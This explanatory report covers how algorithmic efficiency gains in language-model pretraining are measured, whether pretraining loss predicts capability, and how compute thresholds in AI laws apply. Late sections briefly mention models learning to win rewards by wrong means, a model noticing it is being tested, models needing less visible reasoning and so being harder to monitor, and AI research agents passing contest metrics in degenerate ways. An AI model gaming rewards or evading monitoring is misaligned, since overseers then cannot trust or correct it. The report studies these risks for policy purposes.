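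Large developers have adopted Muon anyway. PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used training software, lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant. Muon clearly works at that scale, but no developer has published the same model trained with AdamW, so how much computation it saves at that scale is unknown.

### Savings that need scale to appear

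Muon's advantage may shrink in larger models, but other changes save more as compute grows. Gundlach and Fogelson provide the most detailed evidence in their study of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which considered whether newer methods also improve faster with compute and judged the effect negligible.

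Gundlach and Fogelson trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these multipliers:

| Change | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan advised | 352 |
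| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The changes in the first two rows, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and better data or tokenizers may explain some of the difference.

The figure of 352 is very uncertain because it relies on extending curves from models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets many thousands of times larger than any in the experiment. A small error in the LSTM's exponent changes the result a lot, and researchers have spent far less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers.

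In the same experiments, Gundlach and Fogelson also put older versions of four components back into a modern transformer: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. The old and new transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate. For ordinary refinements like these, then, a small run may give developers a reasonable estimate of the saving in a larger one. But the gains interfered with each other. Multiplied together, the individual gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

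When a saving depends on scale, the apparent speed of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and Fogelson imagine a developer who invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with more compute. The developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against a dense transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model is assumed to be twice as efficient as the dense transformer at every scale.

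Whether algorithmic gains depend on growing compute matters for forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to build the next ones, and progress speeds up even though the supply of chips hardly grows. If past gains appeared only because compute was growing, they overstate what better algorithms could do with a fixed number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm has no effect until developers have enough compute to use it.

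Davidson accepts the argument but expects the correction to be small, because AI companies probably don't measure progress against ten-year-old methods. He guesses that they compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous recipe. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it should train the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

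The inflation in this example is about a third because compute only tripled between the two models, but it could be very large over a thousandfold increase. Davidson doesn't know how companies calculate their figures and asks them to publish the comparison at constant compute. The published methods of Microsoft AI and Reflection fit his guess fairly well, since both companies test changes against a recent baseline.

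### What small contests reveal and miss

Muon had its first success in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

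A contest like this largely solves the problem of weak baselines, because each new entry has to beat a record that many people have already tried to improve. Muon made training about 35% faster when it entered the contest, according to PyTorch. Its steps are slightly slower than AdamW's, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much per step would set a new record by switching back.

The contest provides much less evidence about whether savings hold at larger scale. In 140 seconds, eight H100s at their 16-bit peak speed can perform about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly a nine-millionth of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. The contest fixes the target loss, the text and the approximate model size, so contestants have no reason to care whether a trick helps a larger model. Magic uses speedruns to get quick feedback on ideas but found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big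 ones. It also found that some components that most language models include can be removed without harming performance at large scale.

nanochat, a related project, tries to discourage narrow tricks with its rules. Contestants compete to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks in the shortest time, but an improvement must also work for models with different numbers of layers.

AI agents now enter these contests too. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings. Their roughly 10,000 runs took 14,000 hours on H200 chips and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This 2% improvement is smaller than the 5% that Reflection dismisses as possible noise on its own ladder. A search this large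 will also find settings that suit only one model and one target loss. Because the contest counts steps, an entry could also win with an optimizer that does more arithmetic per step.

*Auto-Research Arena* shows that the result of a contest depends heavily on exactly which quantity it measures. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave AI research systems a small training program and nine goals, such as fewer parameters, less memory or fewer FLOPs. Each system could try up to 100 changes per goal. Every run lasted at most ten minutes on one chip, and the resulting model had to score below 1.05 bits per byte, which was slightly easier than matching the original program's score.

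On the FLOP track, the best system cut computation from 239 million to 52 million FLOPs per token, a factor of 4.6. This isn't a compute multiplier, because the track counts FLOPs per token, not the total for the run. A smaller model can process more tokens in the same ten minutes, so the real saving depends on how many tokens the new program used. The original program trained on 399 million tokens, and the new one would use as much total compute if it trained on 1.8 billion.

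Systems could also easily meet the quality requirement in ways that would harm a real model. On another track, a system cut the memory the model keeps for each request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1. That holds only 512 16-bit numbers, far too few to keep the exact contents of a long document. The model still passed, presumably because predicting the next token of ordinary text to that standard rarely requires information from much earlier in the text.

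Chen and colleagues checked whether the discoveries were useful outside the contest. They gave the collected ideas to a new search for the lowest loss and trained the resulting program for an hour instead of ten minutes. It reached a training loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program at the same total FLOPs. On the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted for ordinary next-token models, a reduction of that size would take about 1.6 times the compute. This conversion is rough and comes from a single pair of runs on different text, but it is probably a better guide to the saving than the factor of 4.6.

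### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Magic claims a far larger saving, at a larger scale than any contest. In September 2026 it reported that its recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOPs, or roughly $500,000 of computing on GB200 chips. It attributes the saving to tens of changes to the model's design, optimizer, training objective and data, but hasn't published them.

To test a change, Magic trains three models that span a hundredfold range of compute and fits a power law to their losses. It keeps the change if the fit suggests a benefit at full scale. Three sizes are much better than one, but they leave little room to detect errors. A power law with a floor has three constants, so it can pass exactly through three points even when they are noisy. Magic reduces the risk of missing such errors by training a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-size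 one every few months.

The main evidence comes from four runs of the current recipe. The run with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOPs scored 0.202 bits per byte on private code, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro with 9.67 × 10²⁴. Magic calculates its multipliers from a curve through all its runs:

| Test text | Against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
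| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The saving on these texts is almost certainly substantial. The largest run of the current recipe used 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about a sixth of DeepSeek's compute, and had a lower loss than DeepSeek's model on all seven texts. The multiplier is therefore at least 5.9 in every row of the first column, a bound that doesn't depend on curve fitting. The exact figures are less certain because the curves are flat. On private code, a 1% change in DeepSeek's score would change the multiplier by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

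The multipliers vary sixfold by subject even against a single competitor. Magic wants to build models for programming and AI research, and its advantage is largest on computer science papers and worked mathematics. It also measures subjects it gave low priority, such as local news and sport, to see what it gives up. A training set with more computer science and less local news will lower the loss on computer science papers at no extra compute. This saves Magic compute, but a developer of a general assistant would have to make up for higher loss on other subjects. Patel and Han's small-scale finding that data has contributed more than model design also suggests that the choice of text could explain much of the gain.

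The worked solutions are the least neutral test. Magic generated them with Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, and kept those with correct answers. A model that has trained on similar machine-written solutions will predict them well, whether or not it is good at mathematics. This may partly explain why the multiplier is 127 against DeepSeek's model and only 15 against Nvidia's.

Magic took several precautions that other developers could copy. It removed documents that overlapped with the tests from its own training data. It couldn't do the same to its competitors' data, so any test text that leaked into that data would favour them. It also extracted the text of the test documents with different software than it uses for its training data, since models can learn the quirks of one program. After finding faults in some of the software that runs the open models, it had another company, Fireworks,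 check those models' scores.

Another problem is that DeepSeek overtrained V4 Pro to make it cheaper to use, rather than minimising training compute. This may have raised the training compute by a factor of up to about three. Magic hasn't published its models' sizes or token counts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fiftyfold saving comes from training a larger model for a shorter time, or what its model would cost to run.

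There are also better baselines than the open models. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient. If the first estimate held on these tests, the advantage over Kimi K3 would be about 12-fold on private code and 16-fold on research papers. Both figures fit the report's title, which claims only that the gain is more than tenfold.

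### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with tuning the old and new methods equally, including at the largest size in the comparison. Otherwise, a new method can look better than it is. An early example is the optimizer LAMB, which had seemed better than Adam for training BERT with very large batches. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and got a pretraining loss of 1.277 with batches of 32,768 examples, compared with 1.342 for LAMB. A simple check, used by Qiu and colleagues, is to halve and double the main settings of both methods. If either change lowers a method's loss, that method needs more tuning.

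Each learning-rate schedule should use the same unit as the training budget, such as hours or FLOPs, and end when the budget runs out. Researchers can then compare final losses without guessing how much further the loss of an unfinished run would have fallen.

The test should cover several budgets and include at least one larger run that was not used to fit the curves. Tian and colleagues did this for mixture-of-experts models, predicting a sevenfold saving and then training a pair of models to check it. Each method should also use its own best model size. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter with Adam and 7.4 with Muon, so a fixed ratio slightly favours one of them. If a developer plans to overtrain, the comparison should also include long runs.

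A report of a saving should state the hardware and the FLOPs, chip-hours and amount of text used, because a method can reduce one of these quantities while increasing another. The FLOPs should include work outside the model being trained, such as the iterations in the Muon optimizer or running the reference model that scores tokens in Rho-1. The report should also give the model's size, since a method that saves computation in training may produce a model that needs more computation to use.

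The test text should come from someone with no stake in the result, cover many subjects and stay private until the models have finished training. An outside group could keep such a collection and score every developer's model on it in bits per byte. Developers would need to let the group run their models and disclose the compute they used, but they could keep their training recipes private.

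## What fewer operations mean for capability and for compute limits

Even a fair comparison of loss per FLOP measures only how well models predict text. Developers want models that can write working programs and solve hard problems, and governments want to know which models could be dangerous. Both use pretraining figures as substitutes. Developers use loss to guide their decisions, and several laws define which models they cover by training compute. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures that can be used to check how well loss and training compute serve these purposes.

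### Loss as a forecast of ability

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss per token. A chart of log-perplexity is therefore a chart of loss.

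Benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, while loss can keep falling until it nears its floor. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the debate, Pachocki sees other advantages in loss: it sums up broad ability in one number, can give early signs of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

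Loss is much less useful for predicting particular abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer who knows the next model's loss will be 0.03 lower can expect a stronger model, but can't tell from that whether it could break into a computer network.

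### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, measured on the company's private code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. If these are ordinary losses per token, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4o to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, soon analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. METR later widened the estimate to a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the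 Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The losses show when the decline sped up, but not how much of it came from compute, data or algorithms. OpenAI's chart plots them by date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes it used training FLOPs instead. On the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted for ordinary next-token models, cutting the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 would take about 16 times the compute. OpenAI could have reached the same point on the chart by using 16 times as many FLOPs with its old recipe, the same number with a new recipe whose compute multiplier was 16, or four times as many with a multiplier of four. The figure of 16 is rough because the curve comes from different text and has no floor. To separate the causes, METR would need the compute used for each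 model, and ideally the loss of an old recipe at a new budget.

The sudden change may also have a fairly mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may then have put a backlog of ideas and compute to use within a few months. The earlier figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. The loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, well below the recent rate. If gw is right, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out.

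Some of the chart's shape could also come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the chart doesn't correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. But the tokenizer changed almost two years before the break, so it can't explain the steep decline in 2026.

Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, has a much less obvious break. On Anthropic's own test text, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and to 0.225 for its strongest unreleased model, from November. From April to November, the loss therefore fell by 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss probably fell faster in 2026, but the evidence is less clear than for OpenAI. The two companies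 used different text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Anthropic published its curve in Jared Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now the company's chief science officer, agrees that loss forecasts a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

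OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmarks. 机器之心 took both sets of figures from the companies' charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
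| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is clearly weaker, so a rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

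Capability scores and pretraining loss also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without this training. At the slower rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken almost four years. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR saw no matching change in the trend of capability scores.

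In a research note of 5 December, METR's staff suggest that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem in stages. The benchmarks let models write as much as they need, so a model that gets better at using long outputs can score higher with hardly any change in its loss. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, and Techkoll points out that METR's research notes get less review than its reports.

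Loss can still help developers choose a pretraining recipe when reinforcement learning follows. Four Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 have losses of 0.250, 0.248, 0.243 and 0.237, and their scores rise as loss falls, from 169.9 to 174.6, 177.4 and 179.4. One unreleased model is an exception, with a loss of 0.238 but a score of only 175.8. A developer who plans to give two candidate models the same later training can reasonably prefer the one with the lower loss. Someone comparing models from different companies or years has much less reason to rely on loss.

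### How a developer could game a loss limit

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity (which is calculated from loss) and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replies that a developer could satisfy such a limit by making its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or switch to a diffusion model. These changes don't have to weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. Lowering a capability score is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

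Developers can also have honest reasons for several of these changes. Yano and colleagues trained a model without lowering the learning rate, and it did better after fine-tuning, even though this choice raised its loss by almost as much as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra (measured on different text). An inspector who found the same choice in a new model could not tell from the loss whether the developer meant to hide anything.

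*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model has infinite perplexity on normal text because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Auditors who could read the training code and data would notice this. They could also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Unusual tokenizers and training objectives are harder cases, because it may be unclear what counts as gaming the perplexity limit.

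Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with very intense reinforcement learning. Mistakes in reward design can then teach a model to seek high scores by the wrong means. Anthropic tested four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour, and the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan calls this result preliminary, since the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was in a test. Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor, as OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

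### Laws that count FLOPs

Existing laws set their thresholds by training compute rather than loss. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOPs. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

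On chips that each achieve 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs costs about $8 million and one of 10²⁶ about $83 million. By the 6ND rule, Beam, MAI-Base-1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵, while MAI-Base-2, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, falls between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. DeepSeek V4 Pro is at 9.67 × 10²⁴, and about 3.4% more would bring it to the European threshold. This estimate leaves out attention, so a legal threshold needs an exact rule for which operations to count.

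On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, some much less, including models that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

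The figure includes reinforcement learning, as the forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement is good evidence that some leading models fall below the threshold, but weaker evidence that the strongest do.

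### A fixed threshold and a falling requirement

If an old recipe needs F FLOPs to produce a model, a recipe with a compute multiplier of m needs only F/m to produce an equally capable one. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models as recipes improve.

Nesov's guesses make a convenient example. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the methods that became available later in 2026 have a multiplier of 3. An equally capable model now takes 10²⁶ FLOPs, exactly at the Californian threshold, and any further saving takes it below. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of m each year, the requirement falls to a threshold T after

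years = ln(F/T) / ln(m)

The answer depends a lot on m. The gains from data and model recipes that Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025 multiply to a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. The disputed estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is equivalent to 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁶ FLOPs suffice | Years until 10²⁵ suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
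| 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Lowering the threshold to a tenth, or 10²⁴ FLOPs, would therefore keep models of this strength covered for another two to four years. After that, legislators would face the same choice, and training such a model would cost less than a million dollars.

The calculation treats the multiplier as a constant, but it often varies. Davidson stresses that many methods save more in large runs than in small ones, so a developer with little compute will probably catch up later than the gains at the frontier suggest. A multiplier measured on loss also misses what reinforcement learning adds, and letting a model make more attempts at each problem raises its results without additional training FLOPs. Reinforcement learning and extra attempts can therefore bring a capability below the threshold sooner than the table shows.

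A fixed threshold also won't necessarily cover fewer models in total. Developers usually use an efficiency gain to train a better model rather than to make the run cheaper, so the largest runs may keep growing past 10²⁶. But the threshold stops covering developers who follow with smaller runs. backslashN sees this as bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, because such agreements assume that nobody can train a dangerous model on a small cluster. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOPs in less than four months.

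Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOPs in a single run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, therefore favours rules that restrict the compute a company uses for research. In the model he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. A law that covers only individual training runs would miss this effect.

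### Thresholds as a first filter

The best defence of a FLOP threshold is that regulators only need it to choose which models to examine more closely. A developer can calculate the compute from the planned model size and number of tokens before the run starts, and an inspector can check it against the chips and hours used. Loss can't be measured until there is a model, and capability tests usually come even later and need skilled people to run them. A university that spends $100,000 on chips can tell immediately that a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't apply to it.

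A filter of this kind should be set low, since wrongly including a harmless model creates some paperwork, while missing a dangerous one could do far more harm. That favours Anthropic's figure of 10²⁵ over 10²⁶. But no threshold that spares small developers will catch every dangerous model. Magic's largest run used only a sixth of the European threshold, yet its model had a lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A law therefore also needs a way to cover models below the threshold. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate such a model based on its capabilities, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve.

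Proposals to add other measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to loss. Larsen and colleagues would support a limit on loss if a third party tested every company's models on a shared dataset. They worry that companies would keep finding better training methods during the pause and that capability would jump once someone used them all, so they would also limit research on pretraining algorithms. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to admitting such evaluators, who could examine the strongest internal models while the public has only weaker ones.
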